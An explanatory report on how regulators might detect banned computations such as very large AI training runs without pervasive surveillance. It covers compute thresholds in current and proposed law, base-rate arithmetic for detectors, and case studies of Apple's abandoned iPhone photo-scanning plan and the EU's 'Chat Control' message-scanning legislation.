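# Detecting forbidden computations on private machines without pervasive surveillance

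## What counts as a forbidden computation and what detecting it means

A forbidden computation is one that a law or treaty bans, or allows only with a licence, whatever machine it runs on. The rule applies to running the program, even if nobody but the operator ever sees a result. This is unusual compared with most computer law. Laws on fraud or illegal images, for example, concern what people do with a machine's output.

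Forbidden computations could range from very large AI training runs to suffering simulations. Some lawmakers and researchers would stop very large training runs because they fear what the resulting systems could do. A suffering simulation is a program that would contain a mind that suffers, if some theories of consciousness are right. Nobody knows whether such a program is possible, but if it is, running it would be wrong in itself. In both cases, a regulator would face the difficulty of finding violations on machines that people and companies own without watching everyone's computing.

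An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run sets the weights using data. The program predicts the next piece of a text, measures its error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, without changing the weights. Both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic on numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built to do huge numbers of these operations at once.

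*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates the size of a training run with the field's standard formula, C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections; inference needs only the first two. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If an H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, a plausible working rate, one chip would need about 2,850 years and ten thousand chips about three and a half months.

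A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, or an amount of hardware, above which a rule applies. An inspector can in principle measure whether a training run crosses one without learning what the model is for. The developer can also know beforehand. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to a passage in the EU's AI Act that says so, based on the amount of planning that training requires. Whether a program simulates suffering, however, depends on what it computes. Two programs could do the same number of operations on the same chip, one modelling weather and the other a mind in pain, and a count would not distinguish them. Reading the code might not either, since theories of consciousness disagree about what would indicate suffering.

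### What the law does now

The thresholds now in law determine who must give the authorities information and do safety work. Under the AI Act's *Article 51*, as it appears in the European Commission's official online text in July 2026, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and class it as a systemic risk. Its provider must carry out safety evaluations and adversarial testing. The Commission can change the threshold as technology advances. However, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP (an association of privacy professionals), the Act regulates only models that companies place on the EU market, and leaves out those they use for research or prototyping before that. On this reading, a model used only in the laboratory is exempt from these duties, however large its training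 run.

California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, developers must publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law currently relies largely on developers to calculate their own totals, but when the state's technology department reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model falls under them.

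New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same 10^26 threshold and similar duties. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a model above that threshold in the state, with penalties of $1,000 a day if they fail to. This duty comes a little nearer to requiring permission, but it is still closer to registration than to a licence.

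From October 2023 to January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Owners of large computing clusters had to report "the existence and location of these clusters", as quoted by DatacenterDynamics. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The reporting rule therefore depended on both the amount of computation and the type of data. For a run of 10^24 operations, an official had to know what was in the data to tell which threshold applied.

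None of these four instruments makes a training run unlawful. The US government has also gained some say over releases, but these come after training. The Center for American Progress reports that in 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad release in July.

### Proposals that would ban or license

Several of the bills before the US Congress also act at the point of release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them as of early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could apply earlier, because a federal AI testing body could require companies to follow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input to limit, and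 a binding cap on it would make any training run over the cap a forbidden computation.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI outright. Sanders announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and was the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The bill would also pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

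The summary defines superintelligence by capability and gives no number of FLOP. That definition makes sense as a statement of what its sponsors fear, but it is hard to enforce on hardware. Testing a model reveals its capability, usually after much of the training is over, but chip readings do not. An agency that wanted to stop the computation in progress would need a stand-in, most likely a compute threshold, and would have to show that it tracks the danger. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that, across the whole field, proving a run stayed under some number of operations leaves open whether that number addresses the policy concern.

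The clearest ban based on the size of a training run is in a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025. As Rahman describes it, member states would forbid initial training runs above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23, and would allow but monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. The ten thousand chips in the example above would reach the 10^24 limit in about three days. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 had already used about ten times that much computation in training.

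### Where the computation runs

Who could notice a breach depends a good deal on where the machine is. A cloud provider owns the machines it rents out and knows who is paying, how many chips each customer has and for how long. Biden's order made use of this. It imposed record-keeping and reporting requirements concerning foreign users of American cloud services, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*.

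When a company uses its own data centre, regulators have no cloud provider to ask about its computations. But Rahman argues that owners cannot hide a data centre big enough for the largest training runs, because it draws too much power and takes up too much land. Regulators can therefore know that the building exists, but they don't know what its chips are doing.

A small private cluster might be a rack in a university basement or a few dozen chips in a warehouse unit. Such clusters have many legitimate uses and give outsiders much less to see. The size at which regulation should begin is a matter of choice. The draft treaty would require registration of any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s.

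A home computer holds its owner's letters, photographs and bank records, and most legal systems are more reluctant to let officials into homes than anywhere else. A desktop with one good graphics card, sustaining perhaps 5 × 10^13 FLOP a second, would need more than 60,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set there excludes individual homes without an explicit exemption. A ban on suffering simulations might still cover home computers, because nobody can say how small such a simulation could be.

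Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks that fit these differences. The first is to check that declared computing is what its owners claim, and the second is to check that there is no undeclared computing, either inside known data centres or on unreported hardware. They consider only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months, which lets them leave smaller activity without monitoring. This scope covers the big cloud customer and the company data centre, but not the basement rack or the home computer, unless someone links very many of them together.

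### False positives, mission creep and evasion

Detecting a forbidden computation means obtaining evidence of it that is good enough to act on. Wasil and colleagues ask that the evidence arrive before the violator has gained much, and that violations be very likely to come to light. These requirements serve the enforcer, and a scheme that meets them may not meet the requirements of people who own computers.

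A false positive is an innocent case that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all innocent cases that it flags. The harm from a false positive depends on what happens next. Police taking away a family's computer does more harm than a regulator sending a data centre operator a query that takes an afternoon to answer.

Mission creep is the later use of a monitoring system for purposes it was not approved for. It is hard to test for in advance because it depends on what future officials will want, but one can still ask how much work the change would take. A program that searches files for one thing can search for another after a small update, while a meter that counts operations is poorly suited to reading private files. Baker and colleagues, who favour verification, warn that without restraint it could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. Their remedies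 include requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Evasion means breaking the rule and escaping detection. A sufficiently rich and patient opponent can defeat almost any scheme, so the useful measure is how much money, time or performance a violator must give up to stay hidden, and how many violators could give up that much. Wasil and colleagues assume throughout that someone is actively trying to hide. They accept that no single method is foolproof, but hope that several together will cover one another's gaps. Evasion also makes published accuracy figures less reliable, because a detector that catches 99% of violations in a trial where nobody was hiding will catch fewer once people know how it works.

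Pervasive surveillance is routine monitoring of everyone's private activity without prior suspicion. Whether a scheme amounts to that depends on who is watched, whether suspicion comes first, what the system collects and who holds the result. A scheme can be intrusive in one respect and limited in another. A court-ordered wiretap collects nearly everything a person says, but it covers one person, after a judge has seen grounds. A speed camera photographs drivers nobody suspects but records very little about them. Inspections of every licensed AI data centre also require no suspicion, but they cover a few companies doing industrial work. A system is troubling when it covers everybody, requires no grounds, reads content and sends what it finds to an authority that can punish. Supporters of AI treaties have their own reason to avoid such a system, because Wasil and colleagues list pervasive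 surveillance among the threats from advanced AI that make agreements worth having.

### Why rare violations produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a regulator checks N machines. The base rate, b, is the share of them that are really in violation. The detection rate, d, is the share of violators that the detector flags, and f is the false positive rate. There are Nb violators, so the detector correctly flags Nbd machines. There are N(1 − b) innocent machines, and it flags N(1 − b)f of those. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, and N cancels out:

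precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

In an invented example, 10 of a million machines are running a forbidden computation, and the detector catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent machines. On average, it finds 9.9 of the 10 violators and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 innocent machines. Its precision is 9.9 divided by 1,009.9, or just under 1%, so investigators would bother about a hundred innocent people for every violator they find.

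Raising the detection rate to 100% hardly changes this. Precision depends mainly on the false positive rate, which would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000, for even half of the flags to be genuine. A second test with the same error rates, run only on flagged machines, would raise precision to about 91% if its errors were independent of the first test's. Often they won't be, because an innocent program that resembles a forbidden one closely enough to trigger the first test may well trigger the second.

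How often the regulator checks also matters. If a single daily scan has a 0.1% error rate and each day's errors are independent, about 31% of innocent owners get flagged at least once over a year.

The regulator can do much better by checking fewer machines. Suppose the same detector, with the same error rates, checks 200 large data centres once each, and 10 of them are in violation. On average, it catches 9.9 of the violators and wrongly flags 0.19 of the other 190 centres, for a precision of 98%. A high compute threshold lets the regulator limit its checks this way, because few places have the hardware to cross it.

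## Apple's plan to scan photos on phones

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check their owners' photos against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* says the check would take place partly on the phone and partly on Apple's servers, just before a photo went to iCloud Photos, the company's online photo storage. Apple postponed the launch after researchers found ways to fool the software, and it dropped the plan in December 2022 without ever switching the system on.

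Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption. Its supporters want it because of end-to-end encryption, which makes files and messages readable only on users' devices. Many platforms search uploads for abuse images on their servers, and end-to-end encryption prevents this.

Apple's plan had close to the most favourable conditions possible for scanning. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to possess in many countries, almost nobody defends it, and specialist organisations already keep lists of it. Apple also worked hard to protect privacy. Even so, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the design was neither secure nor trustworthy. The paper's fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped found modern cryptography.

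### How the scheme worked

Apple could not draw up the list itself because, in the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental body that may legally hold CSAM. NCMEC and similar organisations abroad would turn their images into codes and send Apple the codes without the images. Apple would keep only those codes that at least two organisations, under different governments, had submitted independently.

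The codes came from NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash function, which computes a short code from an image so that similar images get the same or nearly the same code. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) shows a colour photo and its black-and-white copy with identical codes. Slight cropping or resizing would not change the code either. NeuralHash could therefore find altered copies of a listed picture, but it could not recognise a new picture of abuse.

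Apple would then blind the list, scrambling the codes in a way that still allows comparison. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the mathematics. Each code x becomes a point H(x) on an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Apple picks a secret number α and stores αH(x) in a table. Multiplying is easy, but nobody can feasibly work backwards to find α. Every iPhone would receive the same table as part of its operating system, along with the point L = αG, where G is a fixed public point. The phone's owner could not read the list or test photos against it.

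The comparison itself uses private set intersection, a method for finding which items two parties have in common while hiding the rest. Suppose a photo has the code y. The phone looks up the place in the table where y would be if it were listed and takes the blinded point P that it finds there. (The full protocol looks in two places.) It then picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes:

Q = βH(y) + γG

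S = βP + γL

The phone makes a key from S, uses it to encrypt a small package called a safety voucher, and uploads the voucher with Q and the photo, but not S. Apple's server multiplies Q by α, which gives βαH(y) + γL. If the photo is on the list, P equals αH(y), so the server's result equals S and the server can decrypt the voucher. If the photo is not on the list, S is a random point unrelated to anything the server has, so the server cannot decrypt the voucher. The phone does not know α, so it cannot determine whether the server can decrypt the voucher.

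Opening a voucher still didn't let Apple see anything of the photo, because the photo's code and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy, were in a second encrypted layer. All of an account's vouchers used the same key for this layer, and the phone split that key into shares using threshold secret sharing. If any 30 shares should be enough to recover the key, the phone hides the key in a random polynomial of degree 29 and puts one point from it in each voucher. Any 30 points determine the polynomial and therefore the key, while fewer points are consistent with every possible key and so reveal nothing about it.

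Apple could still have counted the vouchers that opened, and a count of 12 would be damaging information about someone. Phones would therefore occasionally send synthetic vouchers, which opened like real matches but contained only noise. In the protocol of Bhowmick and colleagues, the server learns which photos' vouchers opened, with real and synthetic matches mixed together. Apple would thus have known the maximum number of real matches in an account and which photos they might be. Apple (2021) therefore slightly overstates the protection when it says, in a review of the threats to the system, that its servers would learn nothing about an account's photos below the threshold.

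Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could see only the low-resolution copies of the matching photos. It would check them again with a second perceptual hash, which it kept secret and ran on its own servers. Then an employee would look at them. If they showed child abuse, Apple would close the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user could appeal.

### Why thirty matches

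Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. It published the threshold of 30 in a document released on 13 August, about a week after the announcement. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) describes the document as an attempt to address critics' concerns.

Apple had compared 100 million innocent photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It found none in a further test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. For its calculation, Apple assumed a much worse rate of one false match per million photos. It called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, though the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one. The error hardly matters, because the assumption would still be cautious if the true rate were three times what Apple measured, which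 is plausible with a count as small as three.

Take a user with 100,000 innocent photos. At one false match per million, the expected number of false matches is λ = 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1. If each photo is an independent trial, the chance of at least 30 is very nearly

e^(−λ) × λ^30 / 30! ≈ 3 × 10^(−63)

That is practically impossible. A threshold of eight matches would have been enough to keep the promise for this user. A threshold of 30 is enough for libraries of up to nearly six million photos, which fits Apple's remark that it had assumed a library larger than any that existed.

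The threshold matters because of the number of users. Apple's system could have ended up on more than a billion devices, according to Abelson and colleagues. If a billion people had 10,000 photos each and a single match were enough to flag an account, Apple's assumed false-match rate would lead to about 1% of them, or ten million innocent people, being flagged. With a threshold that lowers the rate to one in a trillion per account, the expected number is 0.001. On paper, Apple had solved the base-rate problem that makes most mass screening impractical.

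### Where the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that false matches are independent, but people take many similar photos, such as forty pictures of the same birthday cake. NeuralHash is designed to give similar images the same code, so if one of the forty happens to match a listed image, the rest may match too. The protocol would count them separately, because it counts photo identifiers, and photos with the same code can have different identifiers.

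As an extreme example, suppose the 100,000 photos consist of 2,500 scenes with 40 nearly identical pictures of each, and all 40 always share a code. The account then crosses the threshold if one scene matches falsely. At an error rate of one in a million, the chance of that is about one in 400. At the rate Apple measured, it is about one in 13,000. Real libraries are more varied, and near-copies often get different codes, so the true figure for most people would be far lower. But it could still be enormously higher than 3 × 10^(−63), and calculating it requires knowing how real photos cluster.

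Open Privacy pointed out that Apple had said almost nothing about what was in its test photos. If NeuralHash makes more mistakes on some kinds of picture, such as indoor portraits against plain walls, then an average error rate over 100 million assorted photos understates the risk for someone who mostly takes those.

Deliberate false matches are a bigger problem. An early version of NeuralHash was already in iOS 14, the iPhone software of the time, and outsiders reconstructed it in about two weeks. Abelson and colleagues report that within 48 hours of the reconstructed code's publication, anonymous programmers had made innocent-looking images with the same codes as chosen targets and released a tool for making more. Someone who can make one such image can make 30, so the threshold offers little protection. However, the blinded list hid which codes would count, so mainly people who already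 held listed images could carry out this attack.

Unrelated pictures also matched by accident. Abelson and colleagues show two such pairs from ImageNet, a research collection of 14 million images. ImageNet has about 10^14 possible pairs, so this finding is compatible with Apple's claim that accidental matches are rare.

Apple relied on the second hash and the human reviewer to catch deliberate collisions. The second hash would have helped because an attacker could not study it, although Abelson and colleagues cite evidence that images which confuse one perceptual hash often confuse others. The reviewer was the stronger safeguard, since a person who saw 30 harmless pictures would not report the user to the police. Innocent users were therefore protected much more by an employee looking at their private photos than by the one-in-a-trillion figure. A reviewer would not have helped someone whose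 enemy had sent them real abuse images, as people have already done to journalists.

Offenders could easily have evaded the system. It did nothing on devices with iCloud Photos turned off, so they could avoid it by giving up Apple's online backup. Abelson and colleagues describe experiments in which Jain and colleagues found that an almost invisible change let 99.9% of the tested images escape detection by perceptual hashing. Loosening the match to catch the altered images would have flagged far too many innocent ones for people to review. The system also covered only still images, although most CSAM had been video for some years.

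Such scanning can still be useful, because many offenders are careless. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, report that Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC in 2021, most of which would have begun with a company detecting something on its own service. Of these, 20,038 went to local police forces and started or contributed to investigations. That year, British police arrested or interviewed over 6,500 people for offences related to child abuse, and the authorities protected over 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that nobody yet knows how many of those outcomes the reports caused.

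### The objection to the scanner itself

The main argument of *Bugs in our Pockets* is about what the scanner could be used for next, which better accuracy would not change. The software compares codes, and the codes could come from any pictures. To the system they are "just images", as the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla writes on his blog, Educated Guesswork. Users cannot check which pictures the codes came from, because it would be illegal to show them the abuse images. The list of codes also has to be replaceable, because new abuse images keep appearing.

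Abelson and colleagues conclude that only policy stops such a scanner from looking for other pictures, and that a software update would be enough to make it read text. They would treat it as a wiretap installed on everyone's phone in advance. The average wiretap in the United States cost $119,000 in 2020, and that expense protects people because it forces the police to choose whom to listen to. Once a scanner is on every phone, searching one more person or looking for one more thing costs almost nothing.

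Green Dam, a program that China required on all new PCs in 2009, is a precedent for scanning that goes beyond its stated purpose. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them. It was so badly written that any website a user visited could take over the computer. Apple's engineering was much better, and its scanner would have had only limited access to the phone. But Apple had given in to governments before. It moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and it removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store.

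### Apple's answer and the auditable list

Apple replied that several safeguards would have to fail together. A government that wanted to find people with a certain protest photo would need to get the photo's code into the lists of two organisations in different countries. Even then, Apple's reviewers would see that the photo did not show child abuse and would report nobody. Apple said it would refuse any request to add other images or to give its reviewers other instructions. Because every user got the same software, Apple also could not secretly send a different list to one dissident's phone.

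Outsiders could have checked part of this. Apple planned to publish a root hash for each version of the list. This is a short code computed from the whole list, and it would change if anyone altered a single entry. Users could have compared it with the root hash on their own phone to confirm that they had the same list as everyone else. An auditor in a secure room at Apple could also have confirmed, without seeing any images, that the list contained exactly the codes that the child safety organisations had in common.

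Levy and Robinson wanted to go further. Both held senior technical posts in British intelligence, Levy at the National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson at its parent agency, GCHQ, but they were not stating government policy. They consider mission creep fairly easy to fix. Under their proposal, child protection organisations around the world would maintain one consistent list, with cryptographic guarantees that it contained only abuse images. The organisations would attest to this publicly and let auditors verify it in private. On false positives, Levy and Robinson point to the several independent checks before any police referral. They accept that offenders sharing images with each other would probably disable a scanner, but argue that a child being groomed by an adult would have no reason to.

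These measures address the fear of secret misuse well, but not completely. Cryptography can prove that a list is the one the organisations supplied, but someone has to look at the images to know what they show. Abelson and colleagues add that an insider could alter a real abuse image so that its code also matched that of an unrelated picture, such as a photo of the Tiananmen protests. An auditor inspecting the originals would notice nothing wrong. Apple's reviewers would still stop a false report if they followed their instructions.

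The replies are much weaker against a government that acts openly, and here the critics have the stronger case. An audit reveals a change to the list, but it can't prevent one that a new law requires. Abelson and colleagues say that the EU, Britain and Australia already have laws they could use to make companies search for new targets with existing scanners. They also ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus, two separate jurisdictions, submitted a list together. Apple's promise to refuse was sincere as far as anyone can tell, but a company that wants to keep selling phones in a country generally has to obey its laws.

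### The withdrawal and the lawsuits

In the journal version of *Bugs in our pockets* (2024), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues attribute Apple's retreat to the criticism. Apple gave a similar explanation in court filings, saying it had given up NeuralHash to avoid risks to users' security and privacy, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责，328亿美元CSAM集体诉讼被驳回* (2026). Apple also extended end-to-end encryption for iCloud data, which made it almost impossible for the company to find child sexual abuse images there.

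The filings came from a lawsuit over Apple's decision not to scan. In 2024 two abuse victims, using the names Amy and Jessica, sued Apple, alleging that images of their abuse had circulated on iCloud for years while the company declined to use available technology. Their suit cited the NeuralHash plan. They hoped to represent about 2,680 victims and sought $32.8 billion. Noël Wise, a federal judge in California, dismissed the suit in July 2026, ruling that a 1996 law shields Apple from liability for what its users store (Chawake, 2026, *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple*).

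Wise found that no federal law requires Apple to look for abuse images on its cloud service, although American companies must report those they find. According to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*, she wrote that the victims "deserve better" and called on Apple and lawmakers to act. The plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again but were considering an appeal. A similar suit that West Virginia's attorney general filed in February 2026 was still pending in July.

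The lawsuits are a mild form of the pressure that Abelson and colleagues predicted. Apple had shown that it could build a scanner, and the plaintiffs then argued that it was wrong not to run one. If Congress ordered scanning, the law might face a constitutional challenge. Abelson and colleagues argue that bulk surveillance of domestic communications would violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches.

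### What carries over to computations

A regulator looking for forbidden computations could use a threshold like Apple's, ignoring a single suspicious reading from a machine and acting only after 30. But a lawful program that produces one suspicious reading will probably produce more, so 30 readings may be little better evidence of a forbidden computation than one.

Human review transfers less well to computations. An Apple employee could recognise child abuse, or its absence, at a glance. A computation has no low-resolution copy to look at, and an expert might need weeks with the code and the data. Levy and Robinson similarly argue that if a system judged accounts only by patterns of activity, the police would receive a tip that someone was probably doing something wrong, with no evidence or explanation, and could hardly justify a search on that basis.

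Matching against a list is the part of Apple's plan that transfers worst to computations. It finds only copies of things that somebody has already identified, so it might find a known file, such as a recording of a particular mind, but not a newly written program. A forbidden training run may use the same code as a lawful one and differ only in size. There is also no perceptual hash for programs. A slightly altered photo is still recognisably the same photo, but changing one line of a program can make it do something entirely different, and two programs with no lines in common can do exactly the same thing. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same results.

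To catch something new, a detector has to recognise a kind of content or activity instead of a particular item. For images, that means replacing the perceptual hash with a machine-learning model trained on examples. Companies would probably have to do this under the European Commission's 2022 proposal, because it covered new abuse images.

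## The European Union's law on scanning private messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order online services to search users' private messages. The searches would cover known child sexual abuse images, previously unidentified ones, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them sexually. Critics call the proposal Chat Control. More than four years later, the EU has no permanent law. Companies may scan messages that lack end-to-end encryption but are not required to, and the permission expires on 3 April 2028.

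### From permission to compulsion and back

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. In December 2020 it began to apply to messaging apps and webmail, which cast doubt on the legality of scanning that several American companies had done for years. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, and over the next 18 weeks NCMEC received 58% fewer reports concerning the EU. In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that let companies resume scanning. The exemption covered known and new images of child sexual abuse, as well as grooming, and lawmakers later moved its expiry from August 2024 to April 2026.

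The 2022 proposal would have turned this permission into a duty. If a service posed a significant risk of abuse, a court or an independent authority could issue a detection order requiring the company to search its users' content. The duty would also have applied to encrypted services. For these, the draft relied on client-side scanning, the method Apple planned to use to scan photos on phones, according to Rudl's (2026) article *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

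In November 2023 the European Parliament agreed on a position that exempted encrypted messages and allowed detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval. The Council, which represents the national governments, took two years longer to agree on its own. A July 2025 draft limited compulsory scanning to images and web addresses, while earlier drafts had also covered text and audio, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. The draft still did not win enough support, and Germany's government publicly ruled out scanning without suspicion.

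On 26 November 2025 the Council dropped compulsory scanning and agreed to make voluntary scanning permanent. Italy, the Czech Republic, Poland and the Netherlands remained opposed, according to TechRadar's *A disaster waiting to happen*. Some critics doubted that scanning would really be voluntary. The journalist Ken Macon, quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025), argued that the text would reward or penalise services depending on whether they scanned.

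### The lapse and the return

Negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission began in December 2025, less than four months before the temporary exemption was due to expire. The Commission had proposed a second extension. EDRi's *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages* (2026), an open letter from civil society groups, reminded members of Parliament of their earlier position that after one extension the exemption "shall elapse permanently". In March 2026 Parliament voted by a margin of one vote against letting software assess unknown material, according to the former member Patrick Breyer, a leading opponent of scanning. The institutions did not agree on an extension, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April.

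The lapse appalled child-protection groups. The *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA*, from the child-protection coalition ECLAG, publicised a letter from over 245 organisations and warned that providers would no longer be able to detect abuse material on their platforms. That warning was overstated, because the exemption concerned private communications and companies could still check public posts. Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026) reports that some companies also kept scanning private messages, although this had become illegal. The lapse is therefore little evidence of what would happen if scanning stopped.

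Members of Parliament had voted against the exemption, but the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, put it back on the agenda and they revived it on 9 July, according to n-tv's *EU-Parlament stimmt nun doch für umstrittene Chatkontrolle* (2026). The governments adopted it later that month as Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications.

Negotiators had also provisionally agreed by June to keep encrypted content out of the permanent law. But they could not agree on private chats at their sixth round of talks, on 29 September. The Irish government, which was chairing the Council, wanted a new mandate from the member states' ambassadors at their meeting on 2 December, before another round of talks on 8 December. On the day of the ambassadors' meeting, Reuter (2026) wrote in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a deal on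 8 December was far from certain.

### Known images, new images and grooming

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what companies may look for, and software is far better at finding some of these things than others. Known images are the easiest to find, because the software only has to compare codes. The Commission's impact assessment for the 2022 proposal cited an estimate that PhotoDNA, a widely used perceptual hash from Microsoft, made no more than one false match in 50 billion. Apple found three in 100 million when it tested its own hash. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that maintains a list of abuse images, says the technology is effective and preserves privacy.

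A large group of scientists disagrees, and in an open letter of December 2026 they call detection by perceptual hash "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). They warn that an error rate of only a few percentage points would expose the private information of millions of people. That warning is fair for some detectors, but even if the published error rates for hash matching are a thousand times too low, the true rates would still be far below 1%. The scientists' criticism of security is stronger, because attackers can deliberately make innocent pictures match, as they did with Apple's hash.

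Detecting new images requires a classifier, a program trained on examples to recognize abuse images. The impact assessment relied on figures from Thorn, an American non-profit that makes such software. Thorn said its classifier could find 80% of the abuse images in a set of test data at a precision of 99.9%, but precision depends on how common abuse images are in the data.

If half the test pictures were abuse images, Thorn's figures would imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 0.08% of innocent pictures. If a company then ran it on private messages where one picture in a million is a new abuse image, the precision formula from the start of this report shows that precision would fall from 99.9% to about 0.1%, or roughly a thousand innocent pictures flagged for every real one. Both proportions are invented, but precision would fall in a similar way whenever abuse images are much rarer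 in messages than in the test set. A program that guesses from a chip's behaviour whether it is training an AI model would have the same problem if its designers tested it on data with a much higher share of forbidden training runs than it would encounter in use.

Grooming is even harder to detect. Microsoft told the Commission that its grooming detector was 88% accurate, meaning that reviewers would dismiss 12 of every 100 conversations it flagged. This is also a precision figure, so it depends on how much grooming the test conversations contained. A reviewer can often judge a picture at a glance, but judging a conversation may require reading much of it and working out how old both people are and what one of them intends. Much of what a grooming detector flags will be intimate messages between adults or between teenagers.

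In an earlier open letter, from September 2025, more than 500 scientists said that no machine-learning algorithm could detect unknown abuse images without many errors, and that people could evade every known algorithm. Patrick Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’* quotes the letter.

Offenders can also avoid the present system by switching to an encrypted app, which costs nothing and takes a few minutes. Levy and Robinson argue that a groomed child has no reason to evade a scanner. That applies here too, but the groomer can ask the child to continue the conversation in another app.

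### What the police received

The police have some evidence of how scanning works in practice. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found that 99,375 of them (48%), or about 270 a day, concerned nothing criminal under German law.

The 48% covers more than private chats that software wrongly exposed, though opponents often present it that way. NCMEC's reports also concern public posts and cloud storage, and some come from users' complaints. A picture can also be illegal in the United States but legal in Germany, in which case the software worked as its makers intended. Still, in all these cases the police received somebody's data and had no crime to investigate.

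In Irish data, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the national police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020. They confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. The other 68% fell into neither group. The error rate is therefore 11% if only false positives count, or 80% if every report not confirmed as abuse material counts.

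Even so, a precision of 20% or 50% is far higher than base rates would suggest for a search of so many innocent people's content. This is probably because most detections are matches with known images, and company staff review many of the others before reporting them. The figures are therefore fairly encouraging about hash matching. They are much weaker evidence about classifiers, which would produce a larger share of the reports if companies used them more widely.

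One well-known mistake involved a new image. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a doctor had asked for pictures. His phone backed them up to Google, whose software flagged them, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account, as Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2022. Google's human reviewers saw the picture but did not prevent the error, because they did not know that a doctor had asked for it.

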